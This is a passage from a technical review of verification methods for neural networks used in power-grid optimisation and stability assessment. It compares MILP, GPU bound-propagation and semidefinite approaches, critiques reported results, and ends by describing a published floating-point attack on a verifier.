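The MILP also needs lower and upper bounds l and u on each neuron's sum z, because its ReLU constraints include h ≤ uβ and h ≤ z − l(1 − β). Bounds that are too narrow exclude real inputs, while unnecessarily wide bounds loosen the solver's relaxations. Venzke and colleagues start with interval arithmetic. They then tighten the bounds by minimising and maximising each z over the LP relaxation, in which every β can take any value between 0 and 1. Finally, they repeat this with the full MILP to tighten the bounds further.

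Venzke and colleagues used a shortcut that weakens the guarantees. If a neuron was on for every sample in the data, or off for every sample, they fixed it in that state. This removed the binary variables for about 57% of the neurons. But an input outside the data could switch such a neuron, and fixing the neuron's state excludes that input from the search. The resulting maximum may therefore be too low, unless the neuron's computed range confirms its state.

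### Results on grids with up to 300 buses

For each grid, Venzke and colleagues solved 100,000 DC-OPF problems, varying each demand independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They then trained five networks, each with three hidden layers of 50 neurons. Each table cell lists the worst error among the samples, followed by the worst case from the MILP, both averaged over the five networks.

| Buses | Generator violation (MW) | Line violation (MW) | Distance | Extra cost |
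|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.5 / 2.8 | 1.8 / 1.9 | 1.2% / 1.4% | 3.3% / 3.8% |
| 30 | 1.7 / 3.6 | 0.6 / 3.1 | 2.0% / 6.4% | 0.6% / 2.5% |
| 39 | 51.9 / 270.6 | 37.2 / 120.0 | 6.2% / 64.4% | 0.6% / 3.1% |
| 57 | 4.2 / 23.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.5% / 18.6% | 0.2% / 1.8% |
| 118 | 149.4 / 997.8 | 15.6 / 510.8 | 35.0% / 265.7% | 0.2% / 1.6% |
| 162 | 228.0 / 1,563.3 | 180.0 / 974.1 | not solved | not solved |
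| 300 | 474.5 / 3,658.5 | 692.7 / 3,449.3 | not solved | not solved |

The MILP's worst case is on average 6.7 times the sampled worst case for violations and 8.5 times for the other two measures. The paper highlights a factor of up to ten, but three entries exceed it: the distance on the 39-bus grid (10.4 times) and the 57-bus grid (37.9 times), and the line violation on the 118-bus grid (32.7 times).

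On the 118-bus grid, the worst generator violation equals 23.5% of the grid's maximum demand. The distance of 265.7% from the optimal output means that the prediction is far outside the generator's limits, because the optimal output always lies within them. The extra costs are small by comparison, but a low-cost prediction is of no use if it breaks a limit. The best result is for the 57-bus grid, where solving the MILP showed that no allowed demand overloads a line.

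The slack generator is a weak point because it has to make up for the errors of all the others. It had the worst generator violation in 18 of the 35 networks, and in 24 of them the most overloaded line was connected to its bus.

The worst cases occurred at the edges of the range of demands, so one remedy is to train a network on a wider range than the one it will be used for. When Venzke and colleagues checked the networks for the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids only on demands between 68% and 92% of the maximum, every worst case fell to less than a fifth of its original value. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) instead included the physical model of the grid in the training, which could reduce the worst violations.

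Computing the violations took a few minutes per network on a laptop, mostly to tighten the neurons' ranges. The optimality conditions made the other two measures much harder to compute. Their MILPs took an average of 0.3 minutes for the four smallest grids and 25.6 minutes for the 118-bus grid, and did not finish within three hours for the two largest grids.

### Grid constraints in a graphics-processor verifier

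*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) notes that MILP verification scales poorly because large networks need so many binary variables. α,β-CROWN can handle larger networks by bounding many cases at once on a graphics processor, but the problem must be written as a check that a function F(x) is positive for every x in a box (*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, 2026). A grid has many limits, and some apply to quantities such as line flows, which are neither inputs nor outputs of the neural network. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) addressed both problems.

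To check many limits at once, they verify the smallest of the margins. A single ReLU is enough to compute the minimum of two numbers:

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

Extra layers can find the smallest margin by comparing margins in pairs. If four generators have margins of 3, 1, 2 and 5 MW, the first extra layer reduces the pairs (3, 1) and (2, 5) to 1 and 2, and the second reduces these to 1. Checking n limits takes n − 1 extra neurons. The layers compute the minimum exactly, but α,β-CROWN may still have to relax or split their neurons, as with any others.

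Chevalier and colleagues tested this on a network with 1,000 hidden neurons that predicts DC-OPF solutions for a 300-bus grid. Each load could vary by 25% in either direction, and the verifier checked the upper limits of all 68 generators together. They repeated the check with the limits scaled up or down:

| Limits, compared with nominal | Outcome | Gurobi (MILP) | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | refuted | 43 s | 6.0 s |
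| 90% | refuted | 37 s | 5.6 s |
| 100% | refuted | 35 s | 5.7 s |
| 110% | refuted | 39 s | 5.6 s |
| 120% | certified | not finished after 1 hour | 18 s |

The reported speed-up that "can exceed 100x" comes from the last row, where the factor is at least 200. In the other rows, α,β-CROWN is about seven times as fast. Processing cases in parallel helps most in the last row, because a proof has to cover every case, while a single violation refutes the network. Hardware may explain part of the difference, because α,β-CROWN could use a powerful graphics processor as well as the server's main processor.

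Line limits are harder to include, particularly if the grid must stay within them after any one line fails. The verifier then has to account for power balance at every bus and for which line has failed. Chevalier and colleagues move these constraints into the objective with multipliers, much as β-CROWN does with split neurons. Suppose a generator at one end of a line produces p, which the network predicts, and customers there use d. The flow f on the line must equal p − d. If the limit is 2, the margin is 2 − f, and the penalised margin is

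2 − f + λ(f − p + d).

At λ = 1, the flow cancels and leaves 2 − p + d, which contains only the network's input and output, so bound propagation can continue backwards through the network. At any other λ, the term (λ − 1)f remains, and the bound depends on the range of f. This range has to include every flow that can occur, or the proof is invalid. A range that is much too wide slows the search for good multipliers.

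This method has been tested much less than the first. Chevalier and colleagues did not build it into α,β-CROWN, and tried it only on a grid with four buses and a network with four hidden neurons. Their gradient search approached the bound that Gurobi computed for the same relaxation, which supports the mathematics. An exact MILP showed that the network was safe at all six settings of the line limits. Without splitting, the relaxation certified it only at the two loosest settings and was inconclusive at the other four. The 200-fold speed-up therefore applies to generator limits, and it is unknown whether a similar speed-up is possible for line limits on a large grid.

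### Sub-optimality without a bilevel problem

In *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found a way to compute the worst extra cost without using the optimality conditions. Their networks end in repair layers that keep every generator within its limits and make total generation equal demand. The model allows lines to be overloaded, but the extra cost then includes a high penalty.

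The original problem maximises the cost of the predicted outputs minus the cost of the optimal ones. Chen and colleagues replace the optimal outputs with any outputs that satisfy the constraints. This relaxation enlarges the feasible set, which could raise the maximum. But the objective subtracts the cost of these outputs, so maximising it selects the ones with the lowest cost, which are the optimal outputs. The relaxation is therefore exact. The argument does not need convexity, so it also holds for problems whose optimality conditions cannot replace the inner minimisation. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this on the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit a weight limit.

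The same replacement would not work for the distance measure, because the objective would favour outputs far from the prediction instead of cheap ones. In the two-generator example at d = 2, B could produce the full 2 units, which would raise the distance from 8% to 92%.

Dropping the optimality conditions makes the MILP much smaller. For a 1,354-bus grid, this cut the number of binary variables from 7,281 to 1,353. On the 300-bus grid, when total demand could vary by about 2% and each load by a further 5%, this cut the average solution time from 1,303 to 421 seconds.

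Neither version finished within six hours on the 300-bus grid when total demand could vary by 10% or more, or on the 1,354-bus grid for any range of demands. With a 20% range on the larger grid, the worst input that Chen and colleagues found has an extra cost of about $0.58 million, but the best upper bound on the extra cost is $236 million. This bound is valid but too loose for us to learn much about the network from it.

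Searching for bad inputs was also unreliable. On the 300-bus grid, the solver found an extra cost of $651,164 when total demand could vary by 5%. A 10% range includes all of those demands, yet the highest extra cost the solver found there was $596,984.

A gradient search can find bad inputs faster than the MILP solver. The search needs the optimal cost at each demand, which Chen and colleagues estimate from 50,000 problems solved in advance. The optimal cost of DC-OPF is a convex function of demand, so each solved problem gives a linear function that never exceeds it. The estimate is the highest value these functions give at that demand. On the 1,354-bus grid with a 20% range, the search found an extra cost of $571,253 in 76 seconds. The MILP solver, starting from the standard demand, found $359,722 in six hours.

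### A certificate for each prediction

Klamkin and colleagues argue that verifying a network over its whole input range takes too much computation and leads to overly pessimistic conclusions. A network's extra cost can average under 1% but exceed 100% on some inputs, and an operator who judged the network by its worst case would reject it. They instead propose checking each prediction as it is made.

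As with the dual conic proxies described earlier, a second network supplies a lower bound on the optimal cost. The predicted outputs cost more than the optimum by at most the difference between their cost and this bound. If that difference is within a chosen tolerance, the program accepts the prediction. Otherwise it runs an ordinary solver.

In the two-generator example, suppose the tolerance is 2%. At d = 2.75, the predicted outputs cost 42.7, and a dual price of 30 gives a lower bound of 42.5. The gap is less than 2%, so the program accepts the outputs. At d = 2, the predicted outputs cost 23.2. No dual bound can exceed the optimal cost of 20, so the gap is always more than 2% and the program has to run the solver.

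On a 9,241-bus grid, the method was up to 925 times as fast as solving every problem with a conventional solver on parallel processors, with a guaranteed extra cost of at most 1%. With a tolerance of 2%, it was more than 1,000 times as fast. The guarantee covers the cost of every answer but not the speed, because a batch with many unusual demands would mostly go to the solver. The method also relies on DC-OPF being convex. Without convexity, the dual bound could be loose, and the program could then reject even a perfect prediction.

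### Certificates for surrogate models

Guarantees for DC-OPF networks apply only to the DC model. Since the DC approximation is not a relaxation, a line that stays within its limit for every DC flow may still be overloaded on the AC grid. The DC model is a surrogate, a simpler model used in place of the real system. A neural network can also be a surrogate, and a certificate for it likewise may not hold for the real system.

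Su and Zhao studied transient stability on a 500-bus model of a grid in South Carolina. One neural network predicts the stability index with a mean absolute error of 1.86, and a second classifies states as stable or unstable with an accuracy of 99.15%. They used the verifier α,β-CROWN to check the classifier on 1,000 random states, allowing each input to change by up to 5%. An attack changed the classification in 63.4% of cases, the verifier proved that no allowed change could alter it in 36.2%, and the remaining 0.4% were inconclusive. The average check took 0.2 seconds.

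Su and Zhao then used the verifier to choose a safer operating point. Their first solution cost $19,035.60 and had an estimated index of 61.3. They allowed changes of up to 20% in the output of renewable and other inverter-based sources, 8% in the output of other generators and 10% in the loads. An attack changed the classification within these ranges, and two of the hundreds of random samples they simulated were unstable. They then raised the required index until the verifier certified the solution, at an index of 63.3. The cost rose by $22.20, about 0.1%, and all the samples they simulated for the new solution were stable.

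The certificate covers only the classifier's answers, and at an accuracy of 99.15% about one answer in 118 is wrong. If the classifier wrongly answers "stable" throughout a region, the verifier will still certify that region. The evidence that the grid itself is stable comes from simulations of only a sample of the inputs. The stable simulations are evidence about how well the classifier agrees with the simulator, although Su and Zhao take them as a demonstration that α,β-CROWN is a complete verifier.

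A bound on the surrogate's error could close this gap. If the estimated index were never off by more than 5, proving that the estimate stays above 5 would show that the simulated grid stays stable. The mean error of 1.86 does not limit the largest error. Computing that limit would require bounding the solution of the grid's differential equations for every allowed input, which is much harder than verifying the network.

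Another option is to keep using the detailed model for some cases. *Gaussian process surrogate model to approximate power grid simulators* (2025) describes tests of a program that relieves overloaded lines. A statistical surrogate predicts each test's outcome and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The full simulator runs whenever the uncertainty is too high. Wrong predictions are then less likely to go unnoticed, but they still can.

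*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) applies a similar idea to line overloads after a component fails. Its method runs full AC calculations on some of the cases and uses the results to set a threshold. It then skips the full calculation for other cases when a fast surrogate model's result is below that threshold. The paper finds that guarantees for a fixed threshold depend on a stability condition that fails on real systems. The method's own guarantee limits the rate of violations however inaccurate the surrogate is. It does not rule out a violation in any single case, so the paper does not offer the method as a replacement for deterministic checks where policy requires them.

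## Neural networks checked against the AC power flow equations

Verification is much harder with the AC power flow equations than with the DC approximation. In 2022 Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis tried to compute the worst line overload that a neural network for AC-OPF could cause on a 39-bus grid. After five hours, the solver had not closed the gap between its upper and lower bounds. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis cite this failure as the starting point for their own work. With the DC approximation, the same kind of check had taken minutes on a laptop, even for larger grids.

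No finite number of binary variables can exactly describe a product of voltages, although one is enough for a ReLU. The solver therefore has to split the voltage ranges as well as the neurons, and both relaxations loosen its bounds.

### One semidefinite program for network and physics

Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis set OPF aside and asked how accurately a network has learned the power flow equations themselves. Their networks take the real and imaginary parts of all bus voltages and estimate the squared voltage magnitudes, the power fed in at each bus and the squared current in each line. The true value of each quantity is a quadratic function of the voltages, so the worst underestimate is the maximum of

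xᵀMx − N(x),

where x contains the voltages, M is a known matrix and N(x) is the network's estimate. With binary variables for the ReLUs, this is a mixed-integer quadratic program.

An SDP can relax the binaries and the quadratic terms together. Its matrix has entries for the products of the voltages, the neurons' outputs and the binary variables. Each binary variable β must satisfy β² = β, which only 0 and 1 do, and this equation becomes a linear constraint on the diagonal of the matrix. Dropping the rank condition gives a convex problem, but its maximum is usually infinite because nothing limits the entries that represent squared voltages.

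Their method, Sequential Targeted Tightening (STT), adds the missing limits by multiplying pairs of constraints, as in the derivation of the McCormick envelope. It then replaces each product of variables with its matrix entry, which gives a linear inequality called a Sherali-Adams cut.

A single neuron shows how the cuts work. Suppose a network estimates x², for x between 0 and 1, by h = ReLU(2x − 1). Its underestimate, x² − h, equals x² when x is below 0.5 and (1 − x)² when x is above, so the worst case is 0.25, at x = 0.5. In the relaxation, X stands for x² and Y for xh, and we maximise X − h. (The example leaves out the binary variable and uses the quadratic form of the ReLU.)

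The maximum is infinite until we add the product of x and 1 − x, which gives X ≤ x. The bound is then 0.5, for instance at x = 0.5, h = 0, X = 0.5 and Y = 0. This point violates another product. Since x and h − (2x − 1) are both non-negative, every real state satisfies

Y − 2X + x ≥ 0,

but at this point the left side is −0.5. Adding this cut does not lower the bound yet, because Y can rise to 0.5. The new point violates the product of h and 1 − x, which requires Y ≤ h. Together the two cuts give X ≤ (x + h)/2, so X − h is at most (x − h)/2. Since h is at least the average of 0 and 2x − 1, this is at most 0.25, the true worst case.

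Adding every product would overwhelm the solver. One problem on the 14-bus grid has 398 linear constraints and therefore 158,404 products. STT starts with a small set of cuts, solves the SDP, adds the cuts that the solution violates most, and solves again. In a demonstration on the same grid, it added eight cuts in each of four rounds, and these 32 cuts made about 2,500 others hold too. Each round gives a valid upper bound on the error, no higher than the one before. The user can stop once the bound is below an acceptable error, because that bound certifies the network's accuracy.

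### Comparison with an exact solver

The tests covered PGLib grids with 14, 57, 118 and 200 buses, with loads that could vary by up to 50% in either direction. Each neural network had one hidden layer of 25, 50, 75 or 100 ReLUs and was trained to correct a linear approximation of the power flow equations. STT ran for ten rounds and added between 150 and 350 cuts per round. Gurobi then ran on the original mixed-integer problem for as long as STT had taken.

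The 2024 version of the paper, which uses Gurobi 11.0, reports the ratio of Gurobi's upper bound to STT's for the five best-connected buses of each grid. A ratio above 1 means STT's bound is tighter. The table shows the average ratio, with the range in brackets.

| Buses | Active power | Reactive power | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10.1 (0.98–24.0) | 8.5 (1.5–13.2) | 12 s |
| 57 | 3.7 (0.29–8.0) | 2.1 (0.37–6.5) | 5 min |
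| 118 | 2.2 (0.48–5.9) | 0.91 (0.4–1.8) | 13 min |
| 200 | 948.6 (5.4–1,880) | 273.0 (1.8–617) | 40 min |

Averaging the ratios favours STT. If one STT bound is four times as tight as Gurobi's and another is four times as loose, the average is above 2, even though the methods did equally well. An average of 0.91 therefore means that Gurobi did better overall on reactive power in the 118-bus grid. The huge ratios on the 200-bus grid show that Gurobi's bounds were still very weak after 40 minutes, but not that STT's were tight. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis deliberately leave open whether the bounds are small enough to be useful, since that depends on the training and the application. The results support using STT to get better bounds in limited time on some large problems, but they don't show that any of these networks is accurate enough to use.

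Gurobi found the exact worst overestimate of a squared voltage on the 57-bus grid almost 100 times as fast as STT computed a bound close to it. The objective in this task, N(x) minus a sum of squares, is much easier to maximise because it is concave apart from the ReLUs. STT's bound came within 5% of the exact value while its matrix was still far from rank one, so a bound can be accurate even when the solution doesn't correspond to real voltages.

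The largest matrix in the tests had 599 rows, one for each of the 399 voltage components of the 200-bus grid, 100 neuron outputs and 100 binary variables. Each extra ReLU adds two rows, so a network with 1,000 hidden neurons would need about 2,400 on the same grid. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis consider significantly larger SDPs intractable for this approach, and several of their tests had convergence problems even after they loosened the solver's tolerances.

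They also outline how STT could verify an OPF network, which receives demands and predicts generator settings. The voltages are then no longer inputs and must satisfy the power flow equations, so their products appear in the constraints as well as the objective. They don't test this version, so the paper leaves the 39-bus problem unsolved.

### Power flow equations as extra layers

Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis gave three reasons for not using an existing verifier such as α,β-CROWN. On problems with quadratic terms, these tools were usually inconclusive if bound propagation alone failed. They worked best for small changes around one input, and they returned only yes or no instead of the largest error.

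The first obstacle has since become smaller. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended the branching in α,β-CROWN to nonlinear functions other than ReLU, using a method called GenBaB. One split makes a ReLU linear on both sides but leaves a square curved. Over a range of length L, the straight line joining the ends of the curve x² lies up to L²/4 above it. Splitting the range in half reduces this gap to L²/16, and further splits shrink it but never to zero. For many functions the midpoint is not the best place to split, so GenBaB computes good split points in advance and stores them in a table. It chooses what to split by estimating each option's benefit from linear bounds it has already calculated.

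AC-OPF was one of the applications Shi and colleagues had in mind, and the verification competition already had a benchmark for it, ML4ACOPF. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed it for the competition described in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). A ReLU network predicts an AC-OPF solution, and additional layers calculate how far the prediction violates the constraints. The calculation is part of the network because the competition's language for writing properties has no sines or cosines. Each of the four properties limits one type of violation. A verifier cannot refute the benchmark's instances with a simple gradient attack. α,β-CROWN's overall wins in the competition are only weak evidence of how well it handles AC-OPF.

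*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* reports bounds for much larger grids, with 57 to 793 buses and demands between 60% and 100% of nominal. It compares two kinds of network. A power network predicts the generators' outputs and voltages, and a power flow solver computes the rest. The solver iterates until it converges, so bounds cannot be propagated through it, and the verifier can check only the predicted generator outputs and voltages. A voltage network predicts the real and imaginary voltage at every bus. All other quantities follow from explicit formulas, which can serve as extra layers. A line's current depends only on the voltages at its two ends, so the verifier can ignore the other outputs when it checks that line.

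The drawback is that the predicted voltages imply a load at each bus without a generator, and nothing forces this load to equal the real one. On the 793-bus grid, the implied loads at individual buses matched the real ones to only about 85% for active power and 72% for reactive power, although the totals were within 1.3% and 2.5%. A certificate for the voltage network therefore applies to grid states with somewhat different loads from the actual ones.

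The study trained each network twice, once normally and once with a penalty on the worst violations that CROWN could not rule out. The penalty applies first to voltages and currents. Once their ranges have shrunk, the McCormick envelopes for their products are tighter, and the penalty extends to generator power. CROWN also needs a linear substitute for the magnitude of a complex number. The substitute is the larger component plus 0.414 times the smaller one, which is never too low and at most about 8% too high. For components of 3 and 4, it gives 5.24 instead of 5.

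After training, the study applied α,β-CROWN to the original nonlinear formulas and used binary search to turn its yes-or-no answers into a bound. The search tries a lower threshold if the verifier proves that no violation exceeds the current one, and a higher threshold if the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time. At every stage, the lowest proven threshold is a valid upper bound on the violation. The table shows these bounds for the voltage networks after ordinary training and after training with the penalty. Power and voltage are in per unit.

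| Buses | Generator active power | Voltage magnitude | Line flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 68.89 / 0.73 | 3.44 / 0.13 | 10.96 / 0.00 |
| 118 | 70.98 / 2.32 | 1.32 / 0.38 | 8.25 / 0.61 |
| 300 | 171.85 / 17.20 | 2.73 / 0.37 | 5.28 / 0.71 |
| 793 | 3,820 / 4.66 | 53.0 / 0.35 | 38.33 / 2.12 |

The paper claims to verify all operational constraints, but for most of them it only bounds how large a violation could be and doesn't rule one out. In the table, only the bound for line flow on the 57-bus grid certifies that the network respects the limits. A voltage 0.35 beyond its limit would be far outside normal operation, since grids usually keep voltages within about 0.1 of nominal.

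The bounds fell by a factor of up to 800, but the worst violations on test data hardly changed. For generator power, they went from 1.21 to 1.48 on the 118-bus grid and from 3.80 to 3.70 on the 300-bus grid. Much of the improvement may therefore come from networks that are easier to bound rather than from smaller violations. The worst sample gives only a lower bound on the true worst case, as Venzke and colleagues point out for DC-OPF. After training with the penalty, the true worst generator violation on the 300-bus grid is between 3.70 and 17.20.

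Narrowing the range of demands brought nearly all the bounds close to zero for the neural networks that predict power, but large bounds remained for those that predict voltage. The study attributes these large bounds to loose relaxations and limited computing time (100 or 300 seconds per search, depending on the grid). However, relaxations tighten as the input range shrinks, so the remaining bounds may partly reflect the networks' actual behavior.

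### The worst load shedding after the operator responds

The checks so far test whether a prediction breaks a limit. An operator may care more about how many customers lose power after a neural network makes a decision and the control room does its best to limit the damage. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) studies this question for wildfire prevention. Switching off a line removes the risk that it starts a fire, but can force load shedding (leaving some demand unserved).

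Choosing the lines is an optimisation problem that weighs the share of demand served against the share of fire risk on energised lines. On a 118-bus grid, solving it takes more than 15 hours, even with Jabr's SOCP in place of the AC equations. A neural network can predict the solution almost immediately from the loads, the fire risk of each line and the weight given to that risk. After switching the lines, the operator redispatches the generators, adjusting their outputs to shed as little load as possible.

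The worst case is a maximum over the network's inputs of a minimum over redispatches. Let v(γ) be the least shedding possible for inputs γ on the real AC grid. Relaxing the power flow equations enlarges the set of redispatches and gives a value r(γ) that is no higher than v(γ). By weak duality, any feasible multipliers λ give a value D(γ, λ) that is no higher than r(γ). So for any allowed inputs and any feasible multipliers,

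D(γ, λ) ≤ r(γ) ≤ v(γ) ≤ true worst case.

The dual also turns the inner minimum into a maximum over λ, so a solver can maximise over γ and λ together. The network makes this problem nonconvex, but a local maximum still gives a valid bound because the inequalities hold at every feasible point.

This is a lower bound on harm, so it can prove that a system is unsafe but not that it is safe, whereas a lower bound on a safety margin can prove safety. For example, suppose a town's demand d lies between 1 and 2. One line always delivers up to 1, and a second delivers up to L, which a neural network sets to 2 − d. The town must shed 2d − 3 of its demand when that is positive, so the worst case is 1, at d = 2. If a relaxation of the physics lets the lines deliver 0.2 more than they really can, the amount shed in the relaxed problem is 2d − 3.2 when that is positive. The dual objective is λ(2d − 3.2),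 with λ between 0 and 1. It gives a bound of 0.3 at d = 1.9 and λ = 0.5, and the best bound, 0.8, at d = 2 and λ = 1.

If the operator can tolerate shedding 0.5, the bound of 0.8 proves the network unsafe, because the solver has found a demand at which every possible redispatch sheds at least 0.8. If the operator can tolerate 0.9, the result is inconclusive, although the network is unsafe.

Chevalier and colleagues trained four networks for each of three PGLib grids. Each network has two hidden layers of 32 to 2,048 neurons, and the largest has 9.6 million parameters. Loads could vary by 25% in either direction. A local solver, IPOPT, searched for the worst inputs using network derivatives computed on a graphics processor. The search took between 1 and 31 seconds, and the final AC redispatch usually added well under a second.

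IPOPT needs a smooth problem, so it uses the network's raw outputs, which lie between 0 and 1, and treats the lines as partly on. In practice, the operator would switch a line on if its output is at least 0.5 and off otherwise. The study therefore evaluates the inputs that IPOPT found in three ways, shown here for the smallest and largest network on each grid. In each cell, the first number comes from IPOPT's inputs and the second is the highest value from 100 random inputs.

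| Buses, neurons per layer | Lines partly on, relaxed physics | Lines on or off, relaxed physics | Lines on or off, AC physics | IPOPT time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 32 | 2.28 / 0.65 | 2.89 / 1.99 | 2.89 / 1.99 | 1.7 s |
| 14, 2,048 | 2.19 / 2.05 | 2.28 / 2.05 | 2.35 / 2.05 | 8.7 s |
| 24, 32 | 18.05 / 1.49 | 20.79 / 5.76 | 20.79 / 5.78 | 3.0 s |
| 24, 2,048 | 18.97 / 3.9 | 18.98 / 7.3 | 18.97 / 7.3 | 7.1 s |
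| 118, 32 | 10.45 / 4.68 | 28.18 / 23.07 | 28.18 / 23.07 | 7.6 s |
| 118, 2,048 | 35.68 / 17.61 | 38.68 / 27.22 | 38.68 / 27.22 | 30.8 s |

Rounding the line statuses raised the shedding at IPOPT's inputs for all 12 networks, and nearly tripled it for the smallest 118-bus network. Rounding is not guaranteed to raise shedding, because rounding 0.6 up to 1 gives a line more capacity. The values for partly-on lines are therefore not bounds for the network an operator would use.

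The middle column does give a lower bound for that network, because Gurobi solves the convex redispatch problem to optimality for definite inputs and definite line statuses. The AC column needs more care. IPOPT solves a nonconvex minimisation there and may miss a better redispatch, so its result could exceed the least possible shedding. But the two columns differ by at most 0.39 at IPOPT's inputs, which shows that the relaxation loses very little at these inputs. (The AC value of 18.97 on the 24-bus grid cannot really be below the relaxed value of 18.98, so that difference must come from numerical error.)

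The paper gives no unit for these numbers. The objective adds up unserved power, which power system software commonly measures in units of 100 MW. If the paper uses that unit, 38.68 means 3,868 MW. The 118-bus grid has a nominal load of 4,242 MW, which can rise to about 5,300 MW in this test, so the network could force the operator to shed nearly three quarters of the maximum demand. If the unit were 1 MW, 38.68 would be less than 1% of demand. The larger unit seems more likely, but the comparison with random sampling does not depend on the unit.

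For the largest neural network on the 118-bus grid, the optimised inputs cause 42% more shedding than the worst random sample. But a hundred random inputs are a weak benchmark for a grid with 99 loads. On the 14-bus grid, IPOPT pushed most active loads to their upper limits and most reactive loads to their lower limits, a combination that uniform sampling almost never produces. Chevalier and colleagues suggest that higher active loads leave more to shed, while lower reactive loads lead the neural network to switch off more lines. Testing a few such extremes would have been a stronger comparison. Chevalier and colleagues also discarded samples for which the redispatch problem had no solution, which happened on the 118-bus grid when the neural network switched off many lines, so they might have excluded some of the worst cases.

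Even optimal switching may leave many customers without power when the operator gives a high weight to fire risk, so heavy load shedding does not by itself mean that the neural network predicts badly. The study does not report how much load the optimal switching would shed at the same inputs, so its bounds measure the consequences of the neural network's decisions rather than its prediction errors.

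### What a certificate for load shedding would need

Certifying the neural network requires an upper bound on the worst-case load shedding. Chevalier and colleagues propose to obtain one in future work by adding a convex relaxation of the neural network. This would enlarge the set of line statuses over which the solver maximises, so its global maximum would be an upper bound on load shedding in the relaxed grid. The bound may not hold for the real grid, which can shed more load than the relaxed one.

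In the town example, the worst case on the relaxed grid is 0.8. Suppose that relaxing the network as well gives an upper bound of 0.9. An operator who can tolerate 0.95 would accept the network, although it can cause shedding of 1. Solving the problem more accurately would move the bound down towards 0.8, even further below 1.

A valid upper bound must overestimate the least shedding at every input. The inner minimisation therefore has to run over a convex restriction instead of a relaxation, so that every redispatch it considers is possible on the AC grid. The direction of the result depends on both choices:

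| Model of the redispatch | What the solver finds over the inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | any feasible point of the dual problem | lower bound on the true worst case |
| Relaxation | upper bound for all inputs | upper bound for the relaxed grid only |
| Restriction | value at one input | no bound on the true worst case |
| Restriction | upper bound for all inputs | upper bound on the true worst case |

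If a restriction guarantees that the lines in the example can deliver any amount up to 0.1 below their real limit, the town sheds at most 2d − 2.9, or zero if that is negative. The largest value of this bound is 1.1, which is a valid upper bound on the true worst case of 1.

Lee and colleagues construct convex restrictions by proving that a solution of the power flow equations exists without computing it. They rewrite the equations as x = F(x, u), where u contains the power that generators feed in and x contains the unknown angles and voltages. The function F resembles one step of Newton's method, the standard way to solve power flow, except that the matrix of derivatives is always evaluated at a known operating point. Brouwer's fixed point theorem states that if a continuous function maps a closed, bounded, convex set into itself, it maps at least one point in the set to itself. So if F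 maps such a set into itself for a given u, the set contains a solution of x = F(x, u), which is an actual operating state. If every x in the set is also within the grid's limits, u is safe.

The argument is easy to follow for one line with a resistance of 0.1 that supplies a load p from a source with voltage 1. If the load draws no reactive power, the voltage v at the load satisfies

v = 1 − 0.1p/v.

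For voltages in the allowed range, from 0.9 to 1, the right side increases with v, so it lies between 1 − 0.111p and 1 − 0.1p. Both bounds stay in the allowed range as long as p is between 0 and 0.9. The theorem then guarantees that every such load has a voltage in that range. In this case the condition is exact, because a load of 0.9 brings the voltage down to 0.9.

For a whole grid, Lee and colleagues let the size of the set vary with u and replace the nonlinear terms with envelopes. For a constraint g ≤ 0, replacing g with a convex function that is never above it gives a relaxation, and replacing g with one that is never below it gives a restriction. This produces convex quadratic constraints whose number grows in proportion to the size of the grid. On IEEE test cases, the restricted set touches the true limits along parts of its boundary.

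Using such a set to verify the switching network would still be difficult. Constructing the set requires a known operating state that respects all limits, and uses the derivatives of the power flow equations at that state. Switching a line changes the equations, so each pattern of line statuses that the network can output needs its own restriction.

The search over inputs also becomes harder. Any feasible point gives a lower bound, but an upper bound has to cover every input, so a local solver such as IPOPT is no longer enough. Taking the dual of the restricted redispatch would produce products of multipliers and network outputs, which need their own relaxation. One way to avoid the inner minimisation is to fix a simple redispatch rule and prove that it always leads to a real operating state. Shedding under that rule is never less than the minimum, so an upper bound on it over all inputs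 would give a valid certificate. A poor rule could make that bound too high to be useful.

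## Whether a computed bound can be trusted

The proofs in the earlier sections assume exact arithmetic. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, so most operations round their results. Rounding affects both the bound a verifier computes and the output of the network itself. Solvers add more error because they stop once a solution violates its constraints by less than a small tolerance, often a millionth. These errors are usually harmless, but a certificate covers every allowed input, so it is false if rounding changes the answer for even one of them.

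Rounding errors depend on the order of operations. The common 64-bit format holds about 16 significant digits, and the numbers it can represent near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart. Adding 1 to 10¹⁷ therefore leaves it unchanged. Calculated from left to right, 10¹⁷ + 1 − 10¹⁷ gives 0, while 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1 gives 1. Software libraries order operations for speed, and the order can differ from one machine to another.

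### Certified images that the network misclassifies

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that solves the exact MILP with Gurobi. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and for each dataset took 32 images that MIPVerify had certified. They ran each network in five ways offered by one software library, two on CPUs and three on GPUs.

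In their attack, Jia and Rinard first darken the image until MIPVerify only just certifies it. They then use MIPVerify to find an allowed input whose margin is within about 10⁻⁷ of the lowest. Finally, they add random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of this input and keep those that lower the computed margin. These changes barely affect the exact margin, but they change the rounding errors.

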